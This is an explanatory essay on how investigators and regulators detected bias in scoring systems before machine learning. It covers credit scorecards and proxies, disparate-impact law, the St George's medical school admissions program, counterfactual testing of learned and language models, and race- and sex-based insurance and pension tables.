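# How regulators investigated biased scoring systems before machine learning

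## Early scoring systems and the laws that governed them

A scoring system turns facts about a person into a number, which an organisation uses to decide whether to lend to, insure or admit them. Department stores and finance companies in the United States began to score applicants for credit in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers did so, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Insurers set prices from rating tables, and by the early 1980s a London medical school was sorting its applicants with a computer program. Regulators found that some of these systems treated people worse because of their race, sex or age. In other cases, the parties settled before any court ruled on the allegations. Investigators had paper files, fairly simple statistics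 and new anti-discrimination laws to work with.

### How lenders built and used a scorecard

Before scoring, loan officers decided whether to approve applicants. They often checked applicants against a series of requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could refuse them as soon as they failed one. A scorecard is a table of points for each possible answer on an application. The points are added up, and applicants are accepted or refused depending on whether their total reaches a pass mark. As the Federal Reserve Board points out, a strong answer can therefore make up for a weak one. Two clerks scoring the same form should also reach the same total.

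The best-known scorecards came from Fair Isaac, a Californian firm that sold them to finance companies, mail-order houses and shops. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) reconstructs how the firm made them between about 1960 and 1980. Its analysts picked a few of a lender's branches that seemed typical and pulled the files of closed accounts, some repaid in full and some not. They collected what each borrower had said when applying and how the account had turned out. They photographed the records page by page and posted the film to California, where workers coded the contents and punched them onto cards for a computer. One retired analyst estimated that handling paper was 80 per cent of the work.

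The computer's part was to find the weights. Reichert, Cho and Wagner (1981), in *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*, describe the usual method of the time, discriminant analysis. The score is a weighted sum,

Z = d₁X₁ + d₂X₂ + …

where each X is a fact about the applicant, and the program chooses the weights d that push the scores of good and bad past borrowers as far apart as possible. Later builders typically used logistic regression, which fits the same kind of sum to the logarithm of the odds that a borrower repays. Either way the contributions simply add, which is why a lender could print the result as a table. The weights come from a joint analysis, so the points for one answer depend on what else is on the card. If income already conveys most of what job tenure would, tenure earns little.

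Fair Isaac aimed for ten to twelve questions, because clerks added the points by hand and made mistakes when there were more. A specimen card in the firm's 1977 newsletter, which Poon thinks is probably a composite of real ones, has eight questions. An applicant with no bank account got 10 points, and one with both a checking and a savings account got 34. Applicants with two or more bad marks at the credit bureau lost 40. Some of the numbers defy common sense, such as 35 points for less than a year in a job but only 30 for one to four and a half years. Fair Isaac advised lenders not to advertise the points, in case applicants adjusted their answers, so applicants knew the questions but not the values. An investigator who obtained the card could see both on one page.

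Reichert and colleagues report that many early scorecards started from a rough profile of good and bad customers, to which somebody attached arbitrary points. In other systems, which regulators called judgmental, lending staff chose the questions and weights from experience. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, Capon (1978) warned that point scoring could be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals.

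A builder could also copy past decisions by collecting old applications, noting which ones the staff accepted, and looking for points that reproduced those acceptances. The resulting system predicts what the staff would have done, which is easily confused with who would have repaid. Reichert and colleagues favoured a model with three groups (good borrowers, bad borrowers and people turned down) and gathered 405 closed loans and 243 rejected applications from one bank to build it. The rejected applicants had no repayment record, so when such a model places a new applicant among them, it shows only that the applicant resembles people the bank's officers had refused.

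A small invented scorecard shows how the scoring works. Its pass mark is 60, and its area rating is the lender's own grading of neighbourhoods from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Factor | Possible points | Applicant A | A with area rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tenure | 5, 15 or 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Bank accounts | 0, 10 or 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Income | 5, 15 or 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Area rating 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0, 6, 12 or 18 | 0 | 12 |
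| **Total** | | **50** | **62** |
| **Decision** | | **Refuse** | **Accept** |

Applicant A has middling job tenure and income, the best possible answer on bank accounts, and an address in the lowest-rated area. A scores 50, and the lender refuses the loan. With the same answers and an address in an area rated 3, A would score 62 and get the loan. Even at the same address, one step up in job tenure or income would have brought A to 60, which is enough for approval.

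### How bias enters a score

The plainest way for a scorecard to be biased is to score a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. Suppose the lender adds a fifth row to the card, with 10 points for men and none for women. A man with applicant A's answers reaches 60 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same answers stays at 50. Such questions were routine before the 1970s. When the American Investment Company began using scorecards, borrowers gave their age and marital status along with their housing and job history.

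Credit decisions based on human judgement were also biased. *A Fresh Look At The Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Reizenstein, 1981) recounts the 1972 findings of the National Commission on Consumer Finance, a federal inquiry. Single women had more trouble getting credit than single men, and lenders were usually unwilling to count a wife's income when a couple applied. Some creditors even demanded an affidavit in which a woman swore not to endanger her ability to repay by having children.

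Scores can still be biased after the fifth row is removed, because another input may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the protected characteristic. Suppose that most Black residents of a town live in areas rated 1 and most white residents in areas rated 3. Applicants who match A on tenure, accounts and income will then tend to score 50 if they are Black and 62 if they are white, even though the card has no row for race. The area rating may also predict repayment to some degree, so a lender has a reason unrelated to race for keeping it. Other proxies looked more trivial, such as whether there was a telephone listing in the applicant's own name. This counted against married women, whose number was often listed under the husband's name, and American rules came to bar lenders from considering it.

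Bias copied from past decisions is harder to see on the scorecard itself. If loan officers had for years refused people from areas rated 1 because of who lived there, a builder who fits points to those decisions will find that 0 is the right value for area 1, even if the builder doesn't intend to discriminate. Fitting the points to repayments instead only partly helps, because repayment records exist only for people the officers accepted.

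In a 1964 study cited by Reizenstein, 176 of the 8,795 credit accounts held by single men defaulted, or 2 per cent, compared with 33 of the 4,337 held by single women, or about 0.75 per cent. Reizenstein takes this to mean that single women were the better risks. That may be true, but if lenders held single women to a higher standard, the women who obtained accounts may have been an unusually safe group. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

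Bias can also enter after the clerk has added up the points, through overrides. An override is a human decision to accept an applicant whose score was too low, or to refuse one whose score was high enough. If an officer forgives a ten-point shortfall for white applicants but not for Black applicants, the lending is discriminatory even if the scorecard itself is unbiased. In the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, Paul Smith, a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, says the problem behind a 1999 settlement between the Justice Department and Deposit Guaranty Bank was that officers were free to ignore the score.

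### Unequal treatment and unequal results

These cases fall into two legal categories. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Britain, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. The extra points for men and the selective override both fall under it. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Britain, means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more and lacks an adequate justification. The area rating is the most likely example.

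The idea of disparate impact in American law comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employment case the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to its lowest-paid department. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed that, the company relied on high school diplomas and general aptitude tests to fill the better jobs. White men in the state were almost three times as likely as Black men to have finished high school, and the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the work. The Court held unanimously that the Act prohibited practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer's motive, unless business necessity justified them.

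Britain wrote a similar idea into statute. Under the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, a person discriminates against a woman by treating her less favourably because of her sex. A person also discriminates by applying to her a "requirement or condition" that applies equally to men, if a considerably smaller proportion of women than men can comply, the person cannot justify the requirement irrespective of sex, and she suffers because she cannot comply. The *Race Relations Act 1976* repeats the formula for colour, race, nationality and ethnic or national origins. It covers university admissions, banking, insurance and credit, and came into force on 13 June 1977, according to Gender Equalities at 50's *1976 Race Relations Act*.

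The 1976 Act's phrase "requirement or condition" fits a scorecard badly. A pass mark of 60 is plainly a requirement, but an applicant can make up for a low area rating with points elsewhere. In 1983 the Court of Appeal decided in *Perera v Civil Service Commission* that a factor of that sort, weighed with others, was not a "requirement or condition". The Act also gave considerable protection to a lender with a neutral-looking formula, because a court could award no damages for indirect discrimination if the respondent proved that it had not applied the condition with the intention of treating the claimant unfavourably on racial grounds.

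The United States passed a separate law for credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which at first covered only sex and marital status. Congress extended it in 1976 to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights, and the new grounds took effect on 23 March 1977. According to the White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file of advice sent to President Ford before the signing, a lender could score age only in a statistically sound system that gave no negative value to being old. The amendments also gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. An individual could win up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a class of plaintiffs up to $500,000 or one per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever was less.

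Congress left the detail to the Federal Reserve Board, whose Regulation B lists what lenders may ask and how they may use the answers. Rohner (1979), in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, singles out a footnote as probably the most ominous language in the whole regulation. It records that Congress meant an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, to apply. The test runs in three steps:

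1. The applicant shows with statistics that a lender's standard falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender must then show that business necessity justifies the standard.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another standard that serves the same need about as well with less harm to the group.

In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976), the Board first described the second step as requiring a "manifest relationship to creditworthiness", which is arguably easier for a lender to show than necessity.

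Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, gives a deliberately extreme example in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis collection. Of 100,000 applicants, 10,000 belong to minorities and 90,000 are white. All the minority applicants and 20,000 of the white applicants score below the lender's cutoff. All 3,000 people who will default are below the cutoff, where both groups default at a rate of 10 per cent. The score therefore helps the lender, but refusing everyone below the cutoff turns away 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, or 90 per cent of all minority applicants, compared with 18,000 white applicants, or 20 per cent. The disparity is easy to show with these figures. It is harder to decide whether the score's accuracy should excuse it, and the effects test itself is now in dispute in the United States.

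Few applicants had figures like Bradford's. Rohner reports that no private claim under the effects test had succeeded by 1979. One woman argued that Exxon's question about dependants worked against unmarried people, but the court found that she had not made even a preliminary case. Another plaintiff challenged a card issuer's use of length of employment, then dropped the suit when an analysis of the issuer's applications showed no statistically significant sign of sex bias.

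The credit statute did not cover insurance pricing. The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 had left insurance regulation to the states, whose laws commonly require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". That last phrase has traditionally meant a price difference that expected claims do not support, so a table that charged men and women differently could meet the requirement if their expected claims differed. In Britain, by contrast, the same race statute covered insurers, banks and universities.

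### Who could demand the evidence

An applicant saw only one decision, so finding a pattern of bias required access to the scorecard, the files or the totals. Powers to obtain these varied widely.

In Britain, the *Race Relations Act 1976* created the Commission for Racial Equality and allowed it to open formal investigations on its own initiative. The Commission could require people to supply written information, give oral evidence and produce documents, but only if the Secretary of State authorised it, or if the terms of reference named a person whom it believed might be breaking the law and confined the inquiry to those acts. It could ask a county court to enforce these demands, and anyone who destroyed or falsified required documents could be fined up to £400. It had to publish its findings or open them to inspection. If it found a breach, it could serve a non-discrimination notice, which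 ordered the offender to stop and to report what had changed, and it could seek an injunction against a persistent offender within the next five years. Individuals had a weaker power to question the other side using a prescribed form, and a court could draw its own conclusions from silence or evasion.

Several American agencies had powers over credit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, dealt with retailers and finance companies. One of its early orders was against Alden's, a Chicago mail-order house that automatically rejected anyone whose occupation was "waitress" but had no such rule for waiters. Alden's agreed to stop without admitting a violation. The Justice Department could sue any lender over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, on its own initiative or after another agency referred the case.

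Five federal agencies supervised banks and savings institutions. Unlike the other regulators, their examiners visited regularly and could read loan files without first accusing anyone. Smith notes that by the end of the 1990s, their procedures included reviewing scoring models for validity and fairness. State insurance departments had comparable access to insurers. They could examine companies' books and, in many states, review or reject their rates, though what they looked for depended on each state's law.

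### What changes with a learned model

All these bodies could expect to be able to read a scorecard once they had it. That is often not possible with a learned model, a system whose decision rule is fitted by machine learning to many examples and inputs. The two are less different than they sound, since Fair Isaac's scorecards also came from a computer's analysis of past cases. Scoring had also begun to use more than a single table well before 2007, when the Federal Reserve Board counted ten scorecards, each for a different kind of borrower, within the standard FICO score, Fair Isaac's widely used credit rating. But a typical credit score still used only eight to fifteen characteristics, and each answer had a fixed value within any one scorecard.

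A learned model may use hundreds of inputs and let the effect of one depend on the others. It may have no row for area that an investigator could remove, and several inputs that look harmless can together provide the same information as the area rating. On the invented card, moving from area 1 to area 3 adds 12 points to every applicant's score. In a learned model, the same move might give applicant A a passing score, make no difference for someone with longer job tenure, and lower a third person's score. An investigator would usually have to run the model to find out its effect on each applicant.

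## Changing one answer and rerunning the program: St George's medical school

The simplest way to find out whether a scoring system uses race or sex is to run it on one applicant, change the recorded race or sex, and run it again. In November 1986 a lecturer at St George's Hospital Medical School in London did this with the program that chose which applicants the school would interview. The result prompted an official investigation, which found that the school had discriminated unlawfully.

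### A program built to match the selectors

St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for about 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those it interviewed, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial on the case in the *British Medical Journal*. The school therefore rejected most applicants on paper, without meeting them.

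Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, helped read the forms. In the 1970s he began writing a program to do the first screening. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently than a group of busy doctors did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act, later described Franglen's method, and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) quotes from its description. Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to fit them. He accounted for academic performance and everything else the selectors treated as relevant. To bring the program's results closer to theirs, he gave negative weights to women and to applicants classed as non-Caucasian.

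Some later writers describe this as machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, describes the old admission files as "training data" that showed the program which characteristics went with admission. In the Commission's account, Franglen himself adjusted the program to match past decisions. The result was much like a scorecard copied from those decisions, but a person had chosen to include race and had set its weight.

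By 1979 the program's results closely matched the selection panel's gradings. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95 per cent correlation, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the two agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. These measures differ, because two sets of marks can correlate strongly even if one is always harsher. Agreement can also be high simply because most applicants are rejected. The panel turned away three in four, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time on whom to interview.

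Neither measure shows whether the panel was fair. If the selectors marked down women and ethnic minorities, a program that did the same would match their decisions better than one that ignored race and sex. Franglen could have measured how much the match depended on the weights for race and sex by setting both to zero and repeating the comparison.

By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The national application form had no question about race, so the school guessed it from surname and place of birth. A Black applicant with an English surname and a London birthplace would probably have counted as Caucasian, and a white applicant with an unfamiliar surname might not have. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program did the classifying, but the man who exposed it remembers questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen, which suggests that the operator typed in the answers.

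### From 19 to 37

Joseph Collier was a senior lecturer in clinical pharmacology at St George's. In March 1986 he and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, published a count of surnames among final-year students at London's medical schools and concluded that the schools probably discriminated by race and sex in choosing students. Collier did not yet know how his own school's program worked. He had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed, and guessed that it was a score. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students and got one reply, which did not answer his question. The dean told him in a corridor that Collier would not understand the program.

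In an account written more than thirty years later, Collier says he found out by chance when he walked past an open door and saw William Evans, a junior administrator, entering applications into the program. Evans was halfway through one, and Collier asked him to make the applicant male and Caucasian. The program gave a score of 19. Collier then asked Evans to change the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the school would interview the applicant with 19 and reject the one with 37.

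Nothing else on the form had changed, so exam results, school and references could not explain the 18-point difference. Two real applicants always differ in other ways, and an investigator who compares them has to argue about which differences mattered. Collier avoided this problem by using only one applicant. He also did not need to understand the program, despite what the dean thought. His test closely matched the legal definition of direct discrimination.

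Because Collier changed both entries at once, the test measured their joint effect. The 18 points could have come entirely from race or entirely from sex. They could also have included an extra penalty that fell only on women who were also non-Caucasian. Two more runs would have separated these possibilities, one for a Caucasian woman and one for a non-Caucasian man. Subtracting 19 from each result gives the separate effects of sex and race. Any part of the 18 points that those two effects don't account for is an interaction:

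interaction = 37 − (score as non-Caucasian man) − (score as Caucasian woman) + 19

In a program that simply adds up points, the interaction is zero.

IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and that being a woman worsened it by 3 on average. It describes these as points taken off, but on the scale Collier saw they must have been points added. Together they come to 18, the same as the gap on Evans's screen. If the program did add the two weights, the four versions of the application would have scored as follows.

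| The same applicant entered as | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian man | 19 | Collier's test |
| Caucasian woman | 22 | Calculated from the weights |
| Non-Caucasian man | 34 | Calculated from the weights |
| Non-Caucasian woman | 37 | Collier's test |

This agrees with what Evans told Collier at the time, that the program counted much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women. But "on average" suggests that the penalty for women varied between applicants, which a single form cannot show. An investigator would need to run all four versions on a few dozen forms and check whether the differences stayed the same.

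Franglen walked in while Collier was still in the office. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop at once. Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", which suggests that earlier versions carried heavier penalties.

### The Commission's finding and the estimate of 60

The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, with copies to the dean and to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination. The Commission for Racial Equality opened a formal investigation, and the school cooperated fully. The Commission's report, published in February 1988, concluded that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds through its program. Lowry and Macpherson write that the Commission found both racial and sexual discrimination, although its statute covered only race.

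The program had an explicit weight for race, so the Commission did not have to identify a "requirement or condition", the awkward test that the law set for indirect discrimination. The school also could not justify the weight by citing Franglen's wish for consistency, because the Act allowed justification as a defence only for indirect discrimination.

The Commission also found that the program had "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". The 90–95 per cent match is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If it means agreement on individual applicants, the program and the panel still differed on 5 to 10 per cent of them, or 100 to 200 people in a year with 2,000 applicants. That is more than the number the Commission thought the bias had affected, so a program could have matched the panel this well and still added a bias of its own. The better evidence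 is that Franglen put the two weights in because they brought the scores closer to the selectors' decisions.

The best-known number from the case is 60, but accounts differ on whom it includes. Lowry and Macpherson, writing within a fortnight of the report, say that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge's *Figure it out* (*Times Higher Education*, 1995) refers to up to 60 non-Caucasian candidates in one year, which leaves out white women. John Wrench, in a paper in Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), gives an estimated sixty a year who were "black and/or female". IEEE Spectrum gives up to 60 a year out of 2,500 applicants.

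The difference between "in one year" and "each year" matters most because Collier says the school used the program for four years, so the total could be 60 or as many as 240. The editorial's version is probably the safest, because it appeared so soon after the report and gave the figure as an upper limit. Sixty is 3 per cent of 2,000 applicants, but the school held only about 500 interviews a year. At the usual rate, about 42 of the 60 would have received offers.

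An invented example with six applicants and four interviews shows how a penalty as large as 15 points could deny so few people an interview. It uses the reported weights, and lower scores are better.

| Applicant | Score before weights | Weight | Total | Interview? | Interview if the weights are removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Caucasian man | 12 | 0 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Q, non-Caucasian man | 4 | 15 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
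| R, Caucasian woman | 17 | 3 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| S, Caucasian man | 21 | 0 | 21 | Yes | No |
| T, non-Caucasian woman | 14 | 18 | 32 | No | Yes |
| U, non-Caucasian man | 25 | 15 | 40 | No | No |

Four of the six applicants are penalised, but only T loses an interview because of it, and S gets that interview instead. Q scores well enough to get an interview despite losing 15 points, and U would not have got one even without the penalty. An investigator with the program and a year's applications could count the people in T's position by rescoring everyone without the weights. That count would be much smaller than the number of people the program had treated less favourably.

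### Why the school did not see it

About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European surnames, a higher share than at most neighbouring medical schools. At Westminster Medical School the figure was 5 per cent. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

The comparison is misleading because it leaves out who applied. In the invented example, one of the four people interviewed, or 25 per cent, is non-Caucasian. That would look high beside a school with 5 per cent, but half of the applicants are non-Caucasian, so the weights have halved their share of the interviews. St George's could not directly compare the racial mix of its applicants and interviewees because the application form did not record race.

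The 12 per cent figure is also weak evidence about the program because it comes from students who took their final examinations between 1982 and 1984. Medical degrees generally took five years or more, so most of these students would have entered in the 1970s, before the program did all the screening.

Applicants could also enter the school through clearing, which avoided the first sift. British universities make most of their offers before applicants have their final school results, then use clearing to fill the remaining places once the results are out. Younge reports that 37 per cent of non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came through clearing after getting the grades, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian entrants, and gives this as the reason the school did not notice a problem.

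Clearing probably explains only part of the difference from Westminster. Suppose that 12 of every 100 entrants were non-Caucasian. At Younge's rates, about 4 of the 12 and 10 of the other 88 would have come through clearing. Without them, the non-Caucasian share falls to 8 in 86, or about 9 per cent, which is still well above Westminster's 5. The figures come from different years, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that St George's also had more minority applicants. The gap between 37 and 11 per cent should still have raised questions, because the school could see from its own records that it was admitting many minority students only after their exam results came in.

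In 1984 Evans told his line manager that the program discriminated. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, the manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". The manager doubted that Collier would take "the right actions". Evans could run the test whenever he liked, but he was a junior employee and his complaint went no further. Collier was senior enough to make trouble, but he did not know what information the program used.

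Accounts of what senior staff knew are hard to reconcile. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum says that staff reviewed it some years later because they were worried about a lack of diversity. They noticed that it scored names and places of birth, and Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. According to Younge, the school said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the program was reviewed.

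There may have been more than one review, which would explain some of the disagreement. But if IEEE Spectrum is right about what the reviewers noticed, the school's denial cannot be true of everyone on its staff. Lowry and Macpherson support a middle position, that many of the staff did not know what was in the program and those who did failed to report the bias. If Franglen did call the effect marginal, anyone in the room could have checked by asking Evans to change two entries and rerun the program.

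Nobody could have tested the old selection panel in this way, because a selector who reads the same form twice with a different name on it will usually notice. By automating the panel's judgement, Franglen had made it possible to prove the bias. Wrench calls St George's one of the "rare and untypical cases" in which anyone can prove bias in selection. He and his colleagues were studying careers officers, the local officials who advised school leavers, and had to approach the question indirectly through matching, which removes many differences between two people but never all of them. They began with records on 2,923 young people and matched ethnic minority school leavers with white ones who had similar educational attainment, which left a sample of just under 900. They then asked 70 careers officers to assess each one.

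### Rerunning a learned model

A learned model is also a program, so an investigator can rerun it in the same way, and on thousands of applicants instead of one. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an early example from 2013 that used only Google's search box. Searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. They write that the system had presumably learned from which advertisements people clicked. Changing the name revealed the difference even though nobody had written in a penalty like Franglen's.

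The same approach suits language models that read job or loan applications as text. An investigator changes only a name or pronoun and compares the model's answers. If St George's had trained a model on its old admission files with no entry for race, the model could still have picked up the selectors' bias from surnames and places of birth. Changing the surname on an application could expose that bias.

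The test finds nothing when the system does not use the entry that the investigator changes. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) gives an example based on American survey data on law school applicants. It simulates admission to a top school with a fixed rule, not a learned model. The rule uses only undergraduate grades and the law school admission test score, with a cutoff based on Yale's median entry requirements. Changing an applicant's race or sex therefore never changes the decision, yet the rule admitted only 0.06 per cent of non-white women, compared with 2.25 per cent of the other applicants.

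The researchers therefore tried other comparisons, including situation testing, which finds the people most similar to an applicant inside and outside the protected group and compares how the two groups fared. Depending on the settings, it flagged between 33 and 78 non-white applicants (0.9 to 2.2 per cent) as possible cases of race discrimination, and between 77 and 484 women (0.8 to 5.1 per cent) as possible cases of sex discrimination.

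Those results need careful interpretation, because the rule gives the same answer to any two people with the same grades and test score, so the flagged cases must come from small differences near the cutoff. The method named in the study's title uses a causal model to estimate what an applicant's grades and test score would have been if the applicant had been of another race or sex, and uses those estimates to find comparable people. This includes indirect effects of race that a simple swap misses. But the answer then depends on a theory of how race affects grades, which the other side in a legal case could dispute. The method also moves away from disparate treatment and towards disparate impact, since the applicants being compared no longer have the same qualifications.

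An investigator making any swap faces a similar choice about what else to change. The invented scorecard for loans has no row for race, so changing applicant A's race leaves the score at 50. If the investigator also moves A to an area rated 3, where most of the town's white residents live, A passes with 62. The first result shows that the card does not treat A differently because of race, but an investigator who reported only that result would miss how much the area rating could matter as a proxy for race.

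The same difficulty is messier in text. After an investigator changes the name on a woman's CV to a man's, the CV may still mention a girls' school and a women's hockey team. If those stay in, the model may still score the applicant as a woman, and the test will understate the effect of sex. If the investigator rewrites them too, a change in the score may come from the new school or hobby.

Learned models can also respond to combinations of features. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group of people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987, 90 per cent of whom have dark skin. If a model marked down only people with all three features, an investigator who started with someone who had none of them and changed each entry separately would find no effect. Testing every combination of three yes-or-no inputs takes 8 runs per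 applicant, but with twenty inputs it takes more than a million.

The average change can also be zero when the name affects every score. This happens if changing the name adds 10 points for half of the applicants and takes 10 away from the other half. An investigator should therefore look at how the changes are spread.

Franglen's program presumably gave the same score every time it read the same entries. Many learned models do too, but language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. For such a model, a single pair of scores like Collier's would prove very little. Suppose a model recommends an applicant in 50 per cent of runs under one name and 40 per cent under another. If an investigator runs each version once, the two answers will match half the time, and one time in five the model will recommend the applicant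 only under the disfavoured name. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the investigator needs nearly 400 runs of each version.

All of this requires access to the system. Collier had it because a door was open and Evans was willing to help. The Commission could demand documents and evidence by law. Outsiders without such powers can test only what is open to the public, such as a search engine or an online quotation form. Dutch car insurers charged some customers more if their house number included a letter, such as 4A. A customer can look for that kind of rule by changing the house number on a quotation form that asks for the address.

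Systems that screen applicants for jobs or university places are usually hidden from the public. Someone who applied twice under two names would see only the two decisions. In the invented example of six applicants, the 15-point penalty would not have changed the decision for Q or U, so neither could have discovered it by applying under two names.

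## Forbidding inputs: race and sex in insurance tables, ZIP codes in credit scores

A law can forbid organisations to use particular facts about people, even useful ones. An investigator can often tell whether an organisation has broken such a ban by checking what goes into its scoring system, without rerunning the system or measuring its results. American courts and insurance regulators used this approach against pension and life insurance tables that had separate rates for men and women or for Black and white customers. It was less effective for credit scores, because lenders could still use proxies for the banned facts, such as an applicant's address.

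### Pension tables that were accurate and still unlawful

Women live longer than men on average, so a lifetime pension costs more to provide for them. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made its female employees pay 14.84 per cent more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. The women who sued did not dispute the mortality figures, but the US Supreme Court held in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher contributions broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment law it had applied in *Griggs*.

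Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and Justice John Paul Stevens built the Court's opinion on that phrase. Many women who had paid the higher contribution would die younger than the average man and never collect the extra years of pension it was meant to fund. The department could not know in advance who they were, but Stevens did not accept this as a reason to charge all women more. He also pointed out that actuaries could find racial differences in life expectancy, and that nobody would read the Act as letting an employer pay Black and white workers differently on that basis.

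The Court still allowed employers to set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the best pension on the open market. Arizona's plan was similar. Its employees could save part of their pay and, at retirement, take a lump sum, a fixed number of payments or a monthly income for life from one of several companies the state had selected. All of those companies used separate tables for men and women. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, a state employee, discovered she would receive $320 a month, while a man who had invested the same amount would receive $354.

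In *Arizona Governing Comm. v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine justices held that this too was sex discrimination by the employer, even though private insurers had set the rates. The ruling covered only benefits from contributions made after 1 August 1983, according to Yohalem, an analyst at the Social Security Administration.

The insurers had a reasonable claim to be treating the sexes equally. Ignoring interest, $320 a month for a woman and $354 for a man add up to the same expected total, about $68,000, if women draw the pension for 10.6 per cent longer, for example 17.7 years instead of 16. Norris compared monthly cheques, and by that measure she got 9.6 per cent less. As long as women outlive men on average, no table can equalise both the monthly payment and the expected total. Better mortality data would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two sides disagreed about which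 of these should be equal.

With equal numbers of men and women, everyone would receive about $336 a month under a single table, $16 more than the old rate for women and $18 less than that for men. Critics saw this as a subsidy from men to women. Stevens had answered in *Manhart* that insurance always involves subsidies of this kind, since healthy people help pay for the sick, and insurers routinely charge fit and unfit members of a group plan the same.

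There was also a practical objection. If half the men took the lump sum instead, the single payment would have to fall to about $331, which would give the remaining men more reason to leave. Powell (1983) warned in *Justice Powell, Dissenting, Arizona Governing Comm. v. Norris* that employers might have to stop offering lifetime incomes. Insurance spokesmen had gone further, telling Education Week (1982) that such a ruling could bankrupt the country's retirement system, but the system did not go bankrupt.

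The ban was narrower than the principle behind it because Title VII governs employers. Insurers could still use separate tables for men and women in policies they sold directly to the public. Heen (2009) reports in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* that pricing by sex was still common outside employment a quarter of a century later.

### Life policies priced by race

Insurers had made the same statistical argument about race. From the 1880s, some American companies charged Black customers more than white ones for life insurance, or offered them less cover, citing higher death rates among Black Americans. Most of the policies were small and meant to pay for a burial, and agents collected the premiums at the door. Massachusetts banned race-based premiums in 1884, and several other northern states did so before 1900, but these bans did not oblige companies to offer policies. Heen found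 that the large insurers generally responded by withdrawing from those states, telling their agents not to seek Black customers, or adopting less visible practices.

Metropolitan Life dropped its explicit racial rates for some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had approved mortality tables that combined the races, although death rates still differed by race. Heen attributes the change mainly to the discrediting of racial theories after the Second World War and to pressure from civil rights campaigners. Because people of both races were living longer, companies could also equalise their prices while cutting them for everyone.

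The new tables applied only to new policies, so someone who had bought a policy in 1955 might go on paying the 1955 premium. State regulators surveyed life insurers in 1988, and 2,753 companies replied. Of these, 52 said they had at some time charged premiums based on race, and 22 of those 52 were still collecting such premiums on old policies.

A large investigation began only eleven years later. Florida's insurance department issued subpoenas to insurers on 25 October 1999, according to the resolution printed in Insurance Journal's *NAIC Adopts Resolution on Race Criteria, Small Face Value Products* (2000). In April 2000 the department ordered one of them, American General, to stop collecting the higher premiums.

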